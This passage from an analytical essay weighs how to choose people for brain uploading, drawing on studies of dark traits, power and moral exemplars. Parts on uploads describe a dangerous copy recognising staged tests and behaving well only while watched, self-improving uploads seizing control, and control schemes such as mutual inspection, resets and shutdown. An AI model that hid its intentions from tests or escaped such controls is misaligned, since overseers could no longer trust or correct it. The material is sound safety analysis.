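Adding a second test improves the selection a little, but adding a third makes it worse. By the eleventh test, the project would have done better by picking people at random from the original applicants.

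This happens because every test rejects a tenth of the remaining people without the trait and none of the concealers. A further test lowers the residual rate only if it removes a larger share of the people with the trait than of the people without it. The second test removes 48 of the 210 people with the trait who passed the first, or 23%, which is well above 10%, so the rate falls. The third removes about 10 of the remaining 162, or 6%, so the rate rises. Later tests catch almost nobody with the trait, and concealers make up a growing share of those who remain.

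For a share *c* of concealers, and with *b*, *s* and *p* standing for the base rate, sensitivity and specificity as before, the residual rate after *n* tests is

residual rate = b[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ⁿ] / {b[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ⁿ] + (1 − b)pⁿ}

As *n* grows, the top of the fraction settles at *bc*, the share of applicants who are concealers, while pⁿ keeps shrinking.

A strict cut-off can backfire in the same way. With these 150 concealers, lowering the cut-off on a single test until it rejects half of the people without the trait raises the residual rate from 2.4% to about 3.1%.

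Nobody knows what share of dangerous people can pass any test, and one third is only an assumption. The harm from extra tests also depends on concealers passing more often than honest people do. If concealers failed each test as often as honest people, the residual rate would level off at about 1.5% instead of rising. If the same honest people failed every time, for instance because they are unusually blunt, later tests would remove hardly anyone and the rate would stay at about 1.7%. The rise seems most likely with a series of questionnaires, where candid people keep admitting to small faults and liars never do.

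A different kind of test can do much better than a third questionnaire. Suppose the project interviews former subordinates instead, and the interviews catch half of the concealers and are otherwise as accurate as the other tests. The residual rate then falls to 1.1%, compared with 2.14% after a third questionnaire. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine different methods when looking for spies, but found no serious research on how well this works.

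It would also help to use evidence from before the candidate had any reason to lie, such as what junior colleagues said about them in a staff survey ten years before the project existed. A candidate who prepares to deceive an interviewer still can't change those answers.

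## Power, character and moral exemplars

Even if a project could screen out everyone with dark traits, the people left would still fight over inheritances, cheat a little on their taxes and put their own children first. Such behaviour does limited damage while they are about as powerful as their neighbours. But a copy of one of them might be far more powerful than anyone else, so the project would also need to know what gaining a lot of power does to an ordinary person's conscience.

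### Why ordinary people are not aligned

Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that people confuse having human values with caring about what other humans value. Two brothers can sue each other over their late mother's house because they have the same values and both want it. By Dearnaley's standard, an aligned agent would want nothing for itself and care about its own survival only so it could keep helping. Even very good parents don't meet that standard with their own children.

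Most people do have a conscience, but societies have still needed locks and police. It helps to go back to *w*, the weight a person gives to a stranger's well-being compared with their own. Let *c* be the cost the person expects to pay for doing wrong, such as prison, revenge or the loss of friends. They will harm a stranger if

own gain − (w × stranger's loss) − c > 0

A fairly decent person might have a *w* of 0.5 and a chance to gain 10 by making a stranger lose 15. Without *c*, the sum is 10 − (0.5 × 15) = 2.5, so they would do it. If they also face a 10% chance of losing 50 as punishment, *c* is 5 and the sum falls to −2.5, so they would leave the stranger alone.

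In ordinary life, *c* comes from the law, equals who can retaliate, and dependence on other people for food, work and company. A digital copy of a person (an upload) that could think faster than any detective, and duplicate itself whenever it needed help, might escape all these constraints. It would then behave worse than the original even if its *w* was the same. Dearnaley concludes that only an aligned AI much cleverer than the cleverest upload could police uploads.

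Dearnaley doubts that easy access to virtual palaces and servants would leave a powerful upload with little to gain from hurting people. Dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, which they can only get from other people. They seldom retire to enjoy their palaces, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

This argument shows that ordinary people would do some harm if nobody could stop them, but not that the harm would be terrible. Someone whose *w* stayed at 0.5 would never cause a loss more than twice their own gain. As a ruler, they might take bribes, but they wouldn't starve a province to build a palace. Ordinary people are much more dangerous if power lowers their *w*, or if they stop caring about others in strange situations.

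Machine-learning systems often fail in unfamiliar situations. For example, an image classifier that has only seen cows in fields may not recognise a cow on a beach. Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust, and worries that even well-meaning AI could give people power faster than their morals could adapt. Dai calls such weaknesses human safety problems. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes Dai's comparison of a person to "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands", which has passed safety tests on only a very narrow range of inputs.

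In one of Dai's examples, a player discovers that a computer game has evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is all right to switch the game off, and whether saving it first makes a difference if they never mean to resume it. A kind person may have no reliable feelings about this, because nothing in their life has prepared them for it.

Gut feelings can still protect people from their own reasoning. Disgust might stop a man who has concluded from his theory of history that he should kill a whole class of people. But disgust probably works best when he has to do the killing himself, and a very powerful copy of him might only have to give an order.

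### Experiments on power

It is hard to tell from watching leaders whether power corrupts, because corrupt people may be keener to become leaders. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues used real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In their first experiment, 162 Swiss business students became leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to help the followers, or take 50 extra points, which reduced the followers' combined total by 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, which reduced that total by 180.

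Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 149 student leaders at another European university (*Does power corrupt the mind?*). The table shows the share of leaders who took extra money at their followers' expense. The figures for Bendahan and colleagues are estimates from their statistical model.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
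| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The extra option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. Even the effect of the extra option is a little fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had left out. Those leaders came from sessions so small that people might have guessed who was whose follower.

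Bendahan and colleagues ran a second experiment to see whether leaders would break a rule they had agreed to. Before roles were assigned, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose taking money from followers, and the researchers announced the result. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. The researchers randomly selected 72 of them to gain two more followers in the second stage and the most selfish option in the third. The others kept one follower and three options throughout.

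Among leaders who had voted against taking money, 47% of those with low power never took any in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. For low-power leaders it stayed at about 14%.

Some weeks earlier, the leaders had also filled in a questionnaire on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that is close to the opposite of the Dark Factor (D). Leaders with higher scores made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that power affected them less. An experiment of this size could easily have missed a modest protective effect. Even without such an effect, honesty is worth selecting for, because honest people who start out better and get worse by about the same amount as everyone else still end up better.

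Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, put 384 people into groups of four for 30 rounds. In each round, every member had 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid half a token to each of the four members, so the group did best if everyone put in everything, but each member did better by keeping their own tokens. One randomly chosen member, the punisher, could also fine the others at no cost. Hoeft and Mill counted a fine as abuse if the person fined had put in more than the punisher.

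About 83% of the 96 punishers did this at least once. Once in 30 rounds is not much, but in three of the four versions of the game, most punishers did it in more than ten rounds. Some punishers could only cancel out the benefit of freeloading, while others could wipe out everyone's earnings. When the other players could not see how much each person had contributed, the more powerful punishers were not significantly worse on average, but their abuse grew faster as the game went on.

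In half the groups, everyone could see what each member had contributed, but no one could fine the punisher. Visibility alone more than halved the average gap between what the most powerful punishers demanded and what they gave, which was 4.0 tokens in these groups and 8.5 in the others. It made no clear difference to the less powerful punishers.

Being seen also mattered in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), a meta-analysis of 48 papers covering 14,871 people. A temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on helping, sharing and cooperating. But it made people kinder by 0.75 standard deviations when others could see what they did, and less kind by 0.37 in private, though the interval for the second figure just includes zero. This comparison uses only 23 of the 106 results, because most of the experiments didn't make clear whether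 anyone could see. If the pattern is real, it is a reason to worry about uploads, since a very powerful copy might be able to hide almost everything it did.

Other findings on power and status have failed to replicate. *Social status and unethical behavior* repeated two well-known field studies in which people of high social status behaved less ethically, and found no such pattern. *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* failed to confirm that feeling powerful improves people's aim at games such as darts. Many experiments only ask people to remember a time when they had power, which is a poor substitute for having it. Experiments with real payments are more convincing, but the stakes were still small. In the experiment by Giurge and colleagues, each follower of the most selfish leaders lost at most €9.

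### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Power could make people behave worse by changing their values, which would lower their *w*. It could also reveal what they were already willing to do, by lowering *c* or giving them more to gain. A project could give candidates some power and watch what they do if power reveals character, but if power changes character, good behaviour today is weak evidence of how they would behave after a hundred years in charge.

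Fixed values can explain the choices in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments. Both selfish options took six points from followers for every five the leader gained, so a leader who only weighed up the points with a fixed *w* would prefer both options to leaving the payments alone, or neither. But suppose a leader with a *w* of zero feels guilty about breaking the rule at all, and this guilt is as bad for her as losing 100 points. With the same values, she will refuse 50 extra points and accept 150.

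The extra followers may have worked in a similar way. With three followers, each follower lost only 20 points instead of 60 when the leader took 50, so taking the points may have felt less cruel. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to a politician who steals a little from each of many taxpayers.

Other experiments also suggest that power brings out attitudes people already have. In one described by SPSP, an association of social psychologists, people had positive or negative thoughts about cheating on a partner and then remembered having power. Feeling powerful made those who'd had positive thoughts more willing to cheat and the others less willing. Bendahan and colleagues cite earlier research in which power made people selfish mainly if being moral wasn't an important part of how they saw themselves. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis covering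 nearly 270,000 people, found that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with less inhibition. That could lead people to show more of the cruelty or kindness they already have.

There is also some evidence that power changes people. Before dividing the money, the leaders in Giurge and colleagues' experiment answered questions about unrelated moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal overdose to a patient in pain. Those with three followers relied about half a standard deviation less on general principles of justice and the common good. Mead et al. (2018) found that being in charge made people feel more entitled, but only if they had high testosterone. Hoeft and Mill's punishers became more abusive over time, although their power stayed the same. But they may simply have learned that nobody could stop them.

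The case that power reveals character is stronger than the case that it corrupts, mainly because these experiments were too short to show lasting change. None of the experimenters took the power away again to see whether people returned to their earlier behavior. History is better for studying slow corruption, but we can't observe how the same dictator would have turned out without power.

If power reveals character, that is not very reassuring either. The leaders were ordinary students, and when they had the most power, 78% in one experiment and 47% in the other took money from people in the same room. Taking a few euros from a classmate is far less serious than starving a province, but it shows that passing a test for dark traits would not be enough.

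### Choosing people for their goodness

A project could look for unusually good people, which is different from rejecting dangerous ones. Someone with no dark traits may still never help anyone, perhaps because he is timid or lazy.

In her 2017 book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski proposes that we identify good people through admiration. She draws on an idea from the philosophy of language. People could talk about water long before they knew its chemistry, because they could point at a lake and use the word for whatever stuff was like that. She argues that people can likewise point at someone they admire and use "good person" for anyone like that, provided their admiration survives careful reflection and new facts. They can then study these exemplars to learn what makes them good, as chemists studied water and learned that it was H₂O.

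On this theory, a virtue is a trait that people admire in an exemplar after reflection, and a good life is the kind of life exemplars want. This would suit AI developers because they could point to good people without first defining goodness.

Susan Wolf's 1982 essay *Moral Saints* questions the idea of copying very good people. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a person would spend all their time helping others, leaving none for playing the oboe or learning to cook well, and couldn't enjoy a cynical joke. Wolf is glad that neither she nor the people she loves most are moral saints. She thinks a good human life needs things other than morality, and that people are right to admire those things.

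The objection seems weaker for an AI system than for a friend, because a powerful assistant doesn't need hobbies such as playing the oboe. Dearnaley thinks an aligned agent must be more selfless than any human saint. But a human saint who has given up music and good food may not understand why they matter to other people, and with enough power might decide that everyone else should give them up too. It would be safer to copy someone who is generous and also likes seeing other people enjoy themselves.

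### Studies of real exemplars

In *Moral Personality of Brave and Caring Exemplars* (2007), the psychologists Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer compared 50 Canadians who had won national awards with 50 similar people who had not. Half the awards were for bravery, usually a rescue, and half were for years of caring for others. Walker and Frimer reported that the winners were more driven both to achieve things and to be close to other people. When telling their life stories, the winners more often described people who had helped them in childhood and bad events that had led to something good.

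Winning a medal may change how people tell their life stories, so some of these differences could be effects of the award. Walker, Frimer and a colleague later sorted the same winners by personality. One group was especially warm and sociable and another was especially thoughtful, but a third had quite ordinary personalities. A person can evidently do something heroic without being unusual in any way that psychologists can measure, so one brave act is weak evidence about what someone would do as an upload.

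Giving a kidney to a stranger is probably better evidence, because it takes months of medical tests and the donor can back out at any time. In 2014 the neuroscientist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues scanned the brains of 19 such donors and 20 other people. The right amygdala, a region that helps people respond to fear in others, was about 8% larger in the donors and reacted more strongly to pictures of frightened faces. Psychopathic people tend to show the opposite pattern. The samples were small, so the brain results alone are weak evidence.

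Most people will give up less money for people they are less close to, but Marsh's group also found that this drop is much smaller among kidney donors. In terms of *w*, donors seem to care about a stranger nearly as much as other people care about an acquaintance.

In 2023 the group compared several kinds of extraordinary altruists, including kidney donors, heroic rescuers and aid workers, with other people. The altruists stood out most for high Honesty-Humility, generosity to distant people and low personal distress when others were suffering. Members of the public did not predict this pattern when the researchers asked them what such altruists would be like. This is a problem for trying to find good people by asking whom the public admires.

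Honesty-Humility did not clearly protect leaders from being corrupted by power in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment. A kidney donor would probably start out as a better ruler than most people, but nobody has tested how donors behave once they have power.

### People admired for a false image

One of Zagzebski's main examples of an exemplar was Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. He died in 2019. The next year, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had sexually abused at least six women, and a longer report in 2023 identified at least 25.

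Zagzebski's theory allows for mistakes of this kind. Vanier was never an exemplar, even though many people thought he was, just as fool's gold was never gold. But this would not have helped a project choosing someone to copy in 2018, when Vanier's admirers had been reflecting on his life for decades. An upload would have copied the man himself, whereas a model trained on his books might have learned mostly from his public persona.

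Some people create a false image of themselves on purpose. Althaus and Baumann note in their essay on malevolent actors that many dictators presented themselves, often successfully, as selfless visionaries working tirelessly for the greater good.

Choosing the most admired people can therefore be riskier than choosing at random. Suppose one person in a thousand is a dangerous manipulator whom everyone takes for a saint. A project that picks somebody at random has a 0.1% chance of getting a manipulator. If it picks from the most admired 1% of the population, the chance rises to 10%, because all of the manipulators are in that group.

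A project can reduce this risk by ignoring reputation and looking for good deeds that required sacrifice and that the person had no reason to think anyone would hear about. Someone who quietly paid a former employee's medical bills for ten years is a better candidate than someone with a famous charity. But secret good deeds are hard to find, and once a project announces that it is looking for them, people will make sure theirs are discovered.

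### Disagreement about who is exemplary

People who know all the facts can still disagree about whom to admire. John Brown, a white American, gave his life trying to start an uprising against slavery in 1859. Three years earlier, he and his followers had dragged five pro-slavery settlers from their homes at night and killed them. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, admired Brown greatly, but many others have considered Brown a terrorist. An AI system that learned from Brown might learn to care about the oppressed, or to kill people when it was sure it was right.

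Cultures also hold up different people as examples. A classic Chinese collection of stories about devotion to parents praises Guo Ju, a poor man who decided to bury his small son alive so there would be enough food for his mother. He found a pot of gold while digging the grave, so the boy lived. Generations of children learned the story as a lesson in virtue, though the writer Lu Xun recalled in the 1920s that it had made him afraid of his own father and grandmother. Zagzebski would expect admiration for Guo Ju to fade as people reflect on it, and for many people it has. But reflection doesn't always lead people to agree, and it can take centuries, which is longer than the developers of an AI system can wait.

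In the 2021 post *Morality is Scary*, Dai gives a more worrying explanation for such cases. Communities give status to people who follow their moral rules with special zeal, so members compete to be zealous and the rules can become increasingly extreme. If this is right, the person a community admires most may be the one who has gone furthest in a bad direction.

A project could limit itself to people whom very different cultures admire. This would probably include nurses and people who rescue children from fires, but it would often exclude moral reformers, at least in their own time. In a 1966 Gallup poll, nearly two-thirds of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of Martin Luther King. Excluding reformers seems acceptable when choosing a single person to copy, since a mistaken reformer could do far more damage than a kind nurse with conventional opinions. The rule would be worse for a system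 that learned from many people, because it would leave out most of those who disagree with the majority.

### From ordinary life to great power

Even someone who is truly good, and whom everyone agrees is good, has usually shown it only in ordinary life. The table shows how different ways of choosing one person would work out if goodness in ordinary life and goodness with great power both followed bell curves and correlated at 0.3. That correlation is about as strong as the link Gillespie and colleagues found between psychopathy and dangerous behaviour, but the true correlation between the two kinds of goodness is unknown.

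| Way of choosing | Average goodness with power | Chance of being worse than average | Chance of being in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| Excluding the worst 5% in ordinary life | +0.03 standard deviations | 49% | 0.85% |
| From the best 1% in ordinary life | +0.80 standard deviations | 20% | 0.05% |

On these assumptions, choosing a very good person helps far more than excluding bad ones. That person would still have a one in five chance of behaving worse with great power than the average person would. If the correlation were 0.6, that chance would fall to about 2%. The table also leaves out manipulators whom everyone believes to be very good, and even a few of them could cancel out the benefit shown in its last column.

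Historical evidence is mixed on whether moral exemplars still act well once they gain power. Aung San Suu Kyi spent about 15 years under house arrest for opposing Myanmar's military rulers, and won the Nobel Peace Prize. After she came to lead the government, she went to The Hague in 2019 to defend the country against the charge of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The generals still controlled the army, so it's hard to know what she would have done without that constraint. Nelson Mandela spent 27 years in prison, became president of South Africa and stepped down after one term, although he could have run for another.

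Althaus and Baumann list several people who had near-absolute power and used it relatively well, including Marcus Aurelius, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and King Juan Carlos I of Spain. These examples are disputed. Lee held opponents for years without trial, and Juan Carlos left Spain in 2020 while prosecutors were investigating his finances. Such a list also can't show how often good people make good rulers, because it includes only rulers who turned out fairly well.

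If ordinary goodness is only a rough guide, how a candidate has treated people in their power matters even more. Someone who ran a care home for patients with dementia, and was as gentle on the night shift as during family visits, has passed a small version of the right test. It is a small version because the care home still had inspectors, and the manager still had a boss and went home at the end of the shift.

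## Choosing whom to upload

Nobody can upload a person yet, so there is still time to decide whom to choose. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron, but they think faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as a bee's, may be possible within the decade. They put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

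Eon Systems' virtual fly has 139,255 simulated neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* says that mapping all the connections in a human brain is far beyond what anyone can now do or afford.

### Why the first uploads matter

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes how a single upload could take over the world. Engineers could give it faster hardware or a better design, and it could use its extra intelligence to improve itself again. If this happened quickly, the upload could become far more intelligent than anyone else and stop other people from uploading. The future might then reflect one selfish person's preferences, which could even be worse than no future at all.

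In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects a great many uploads, which he calls ems, copied from only a few people. Employers would copy their best workers repeatedly, so most wages would go to copies of about 1,000 people. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan, Hanson gives a lower figure of "a few hundred humans".

Suppose 1.04% of the people who pass screening are dangerous, as in the earlier example of a fairly good test. Three hundred originals would then include about three dangerous people, and 1,000 would include about ten. Each dangerous person might have millions of copies.

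Hanson thinks that competition would favour people who are conscientious and agreeable. But he also expects ems to act like people who get and keep power today, for example by flattering their bosses more and criticising them less, which a skilled manipulator could do very well.

The economist Bryan Caplan instead asks on Econlib (2016) why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain. In a later post there, he argues that employers who can select docile people would have little selfish reason not to enslave them. Docile uploads would be less likely to seize power, but they might do whatever their owner wanted, so a project that copied only obedient people would also need to screen the owner.

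The owner's character matters even more because of what identical copies can do together. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of copies who accept deletion to further the group's goals. A government could copy one loyal person billions of times to fill its army, police and civil service, and have a copy watching every citizen. These copies could defend a liberal constitution or keep a dictatorship in power forever. They might also be more willing to start a nuclear war, since a group that lost 90% of its members could replace them from saved copies.

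Shulman advises shaping the first emulations "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". Althaus and Baumann propose screening the first uploads. They see this as an unprecedented opportunity because, if it worked, there would be much less malevolence among uploads. But they admit that competition could bring malevolence back, even if none of the first uploads had it.

### Aligned with whom?

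Wyeth is much more hopeful about uploads. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he treats them as proof that an AI can be aligned with someone less intelligent than itself. He thinks a faster copy of himself would still want to protect his family and friends, and would be sentimental about the original Wyeth.

His weak claim is that a typical upload cares at least a little about its original. He is confident of this unless someone mistreats the upload or runs it so fast that it goes mad. His strong claim is that an upload can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, which he thinks is roughly true of some people but not of others.

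Dearnaley thinks uploading is more dangerous than AI. *3. Uploading* argues that uploads could not solve AI alignment, because only an aligned AI could keep uploads under control. In one of Dearnaley's examples, a person who uploaded early and raised their IQ to 1,000 is helpless against someone with Stalin's morals who has reached 10,000.

Wyeth mainly asks whether an upload would be aligned with its original, while Dearnaley asks whether it would be aligned with everybody else. If an upload of Stalin valued the original Stalin's well-being 0.9 times as much as its own and did not value strangers' well-being at all, it might protect him while starving millions of strangers. Wyeth and Dearnaley would both be right about such an upload, because it would be aligned with its original but not with everybody else.

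*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* has the same ambiguity. It describes an upload as "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense" (AGI is AI with abilities as general as a human's), but it also warns that an uploaded person would be extremely powerful and disconnected from humanity. That person might still be perfectly aligned with themselves.

Wyeth and Dearnaley disagree about what would happen if many people had uploads. Wyeth doesn't believe there are "human values" that an AI could serve. He believes only in aligning one AI with one person, and he would like to live in a world of competing emulations. Dearnaley expects the upload that improves itself fastest to end up ruling the others.

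Wyeth's world might be pleasant if everybody got an upload at about the same time, and the uploads ran at about the same speed. But the first uploads will probably be copies of a few people chosen by a project, and everyone else will have to live with the result. An upload that loves its original will protect other people only if the original cared about them, so the project should give more weight to Dearnaley's question.

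### Who approves of uploading

If dangerous people are especially keen on uploading, a project that asks for volunteers will get too many of them. In *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues looked for signs of such keenness among 1,007 English-speaking adults recruited online.

The participants filled in a 27-item questionnaire on the dark triad and judged 12 moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger in front of a trolley to save five workmen. Then they read a story about Henry Willington, a neuroscientist in 2050. He injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one at a time, while a computer takes over the work of each cell. When the machines disconnect, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. The participants answered nine questions about his decision, such as how moral it was and whether the law should allow it.

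Approval had these correlations with the other measures:

| Measure | Correlation with approval |
|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |
| Willingness to harm one person to save others | 0.26 |
| Disgust at sexual things | −0.32 |

Before collecting data, Laakasuo and colleagues predicted that psychopathy would go with approval. It did in their first model, but the link was weak and stopped being statistically significant when they simplified the model. They then tried Machiavellianism, which predicted approval better. When they put all three dark traits into one model, only Machiavellianism predicted approval.

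Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that Machiavellian people plan further ahead than psychopathic people, and so are more attracted to a technology that might bring power in the long run. This is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The simple correlations for the two traits are also so close that the difference could easily be due to chance.

A correlation of 0.18 is small. Machiavellianism accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval, but the correlation could still matter at the extremes. If both measures follow a bell curve, the 1% of people who approve most would score about half a standard deviation above average on Machiavellianism, and about 12% of them would be among the most Machiavellian 5% of the population.

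But nobody asked the participants whether they would volunteer to be uploaded, and a person can approve of someone else uploading without wanting to do it. Willington also skipped the permits for human experiments, so people who approved of him may have been tolerant of rule-breaking rather than keen on uploading. Dark traits could be linked more or less strongly to volunteering than to approval, because volunteering may also depend on things like courage, illness and fear of death.

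Elena Schönthaler of the University of Graz came a little closer to studying who would volunteer, because she asked people about their own wishes. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself* describes her study of 450 people, in which those with darker traits were more interested in using technology to improve their abilities. Wanting to improve an ability such as memory is still very different from wanting to leave one's body.

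### One upload or ten

Suppose again that 1.04% of the candidates who pass a project's screening are dangerous. That is the risk if it uploads one of them. If it picks ten independently, the chance that at least one is dangerous is

1 − (1 − 0.0104)^10 ≈ 9.9%

This seems to favour uploading one person. But if the ten could act only by majority vote, at least six would have to be dangerous to get their way, and the chance of that is about one in four billion. The better choice depends on how many dangerous uploads it takes to cause a disaster:

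| Dangerous uploads needed | Chance of having that many among ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 0.46% |
| 3 | 0.013% |
| 6 | 0.00000003% |

One dangerous upload is enough if it can get far ahead before the others notice. Hanson imagines some ems running at 1,000 times human speed. If one upload secretly reached that speed while the other nine ran at human speed, it would have nearly three years to plan for every day of theirs. One is also enough if it can do something irreversible, such as releasing a deadly virus.

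The other uploads can restrain a dangerous one if they run at the same speed as it does, can see what it is doing, and control its access to hardware. They also need to stop it from copying itself. If every copy had a vote, an upload that made ten copies of itself would control 11 votes out of 20. Dearnaley suggests giving each original person one vote, shared by all of that person's copies.

Shulman describes a way for groups that don't trust each other to enforce an agreement. Each group contributes a copy to a joint inspection team, and any member can raise the alarm. All their messages are short and public so that nobody can hide a code in them, and the team regularly returns to a saved state so that its members can't use secrets they have learned. Ten uploads could watch each other in much the same way.

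Such controls would have to work very well. Suppose two dangerous uploads among ten would always cause a disaster, but if only one were dangerous, the other nine could usually stop it. There is a 9.5% chance that exactly one of the ten is dangerous. Uploading ten people is then safer than uploading one only if the other nine would stop a single dangerous upload at least 94% of the time.

The figure of 1.04% also leaves out decent people whom power would corrupt. Suppose 10% of decent people would become tyrants if they had the chance. A lone upload with nobody to stop it would then turn out badly about 11% of the time. With ten uploads and majority voting, the chance of a tyrannical majority would be only about 0.02%.

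The main weakness of this calculation is that it treats the ten people as independent. A manipulator who charmed the selection committee might persuade it to choose his friends too. Even ten strangers could all gain from the same wrong, such as voting themselves most of the world's computers, so people who aren't uploads should have a veto.

Ten uploads are therefore the better choice if the project can set up strong controls before it switches any of them on. If it can't, one upload is safer than ten, and waiting would be safer still.

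### A random adult, a volunteer or a nominee

A project could pick an adult by lottery, take a volunteer, or ask other people to nominate somebody who hasn't applied. The table shows how these might compare if volunteers score half a standard deviation above average on dangerous traits and nominees half a standard deviation below. It assumes the test is as accurate as in the earlier examples.

| Candidate | Chance of being dangerous before the test | Chance after passing it |
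|---|---|---|
| Random adult | 1.2–4.5% | 0.27–1.04% |
| Volunteer | 4.0–11.6% | 0.9–2.8% |
| Nominee who did not apply | 0.3–1.4% | 0.07–0.3% |

The figure for volunteers may be too low, because they have a strong reason to hide their traits. If a third of the dangerous volunteers could pass any test, the top of the volunteers' range would rise from 2.8% to 6.4%. At the top of the ranges, a volunteer who had passed the test would then be a worse choice than a random untested adult.

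A lottery would need the winner's consent, though, and most people would probably refuse to have their brains cut into slices. If only one winner in a hundred agreed, the project would in effect be choosing among volunteers again. The project could make the offer less frightening, for example by waiting until the winner died of natural causes. More people might then accept, including ordinary people with no great wish for power.

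Nominees look best in the table, but nobody has measured how dangerous they are, and the half standard deviation is a guess. That guess would be reasonable if nominators knew the candidate well and had nothing to gain. Hospice staff, for example, might nominate a nurse who has been kind to dying patients for twenty years and has never thought about uploading. But a nominator could also choose a relative or someone easy to control, or be deceived by a manipulator.

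Choosing nominees would probably help less once people knew how the project worked. Ambitious people would arrange their own nominations and then pretend to be reluctant, as politicians sometimes do before agreeing to run for office. The project should therefore ask for nominations before announcing what they are for.

### Testing the copy

Uploads can be tested in ways that living candidates can't. Shulman suggests copying an upload and putting the copies through staged situations and exhaustive psychological tests while engineers observe the software directly. For example, one copy might find the password to a bank account, and another might get a chance to humiliate a rival. Because every copy starts from the same saved state, none can learn from what happened to the others.

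A dangerous upload might guess that it is being tested. Hanson expects uploads to suspect this whenever something unusual happens, and to be especially loyal as a result. If a dangerous upload recognised 90% of staged situations and misbehaved in the rest, fifty independent tests would catch it 99.5% of the time. But if it had decided before the tests to behave perfectly for ten years, every copy would start with that plan, and all fifty tests might miss it.

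Even so, such tests could be far better than interviews, because they would show what the upload does when it seems to have real power. But Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the project would learn that it had chosen badly only after the person was dead.

### Drift after copying

Wyeth warns that even an upload that starts out good may drift. He expects most uploads to keep caring a little about their originals, though some might not. Even to keep understanding its original's goals, an upload would have to keep studying that person, which it couldn't do if the person had died during the scan.

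Speed makes the problem worse. Suppose a decent upload has a 0.1% chance of becoming dangerous in each year it experiences. After about ten experienced years, the risk from drift would equal the 1.04% risk of having chosen a dangerous person. At 1,000 times human speed, that would take about four days. After one calendar year, the upload would have experienced 1,000 years, and the chance that it had become dangerous would be 63%.

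The 0.1% is only an illustration, and drift could also be for the better. Hanson expects older ems to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more agreeable. But he thinks that minds become inflexible within a few centuries of experience, and no human has ever lived that long. Shulman warns that competition could force uploads to accept software changes that make them more productive but might alter their values or drive them mad.

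Shulman's main remedy is to replace each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state. This prevents drift almost completely, but it also prevents the upload from learning anything lasting. If a project had copied a kind and conventional person in 1800, it might still be running copies of someone who thought slavery was normal. Resetting would also preserve a hidden cruel streak, so the original choice matters even more.

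A project could instead let an upload change while an unchanged copy checks on it every few subjective months. The unchanged copy would at least notice if its successor had become cruel. But it might also object to improvements, so other people should make the final decision.

### The candidate's consent

A candidate can consent to a scan, but it is harder to consent to everything that may happen to the upload afterwards. The upload will remember signing the consent form, but ten years later it may want to stop working and may not feel bound by the form, just as a middle-aged man may not feel bound by a promise he made at eighteen.

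Some people may sincerely not mind being reset or deleted. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. A candidate who takes the first view might see deletion as no worse than losing the memory of an evening. But the soldier in Shulman's example, who is willing to die for her country a hundred million times, is very unusual, and her devotion could be frightening if she served the wrong cause.

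Treating uploads well often conflicts with safety. Dearnaley argues that uploads need rights as close as possible to those of other people, because they will have human desires and will resent being slaves. But a safety-minded project would test copies without telling them, limit their speed, forbid them to reproduce and keep the power to switch them off. Dearnaley accepts some such restrictions, since uploads would otherwise have huge advantages over everyone else.

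The restrictions would also affect who agreed to be uploaded. Dearnaley thinks people would refuse to become slaves or second-class citizens, except perhaps if uploading were their only way to escape death. Very harsh terms might therefore put off the kind nurse but attract people desperate to live and manipulators who expected to break the rules later. A project would probably get better candidates by promising each upload a comfortable life and the right to retire after a fixed term, but not letting it copy itself or speed itself up.

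## Choosing demonstrators

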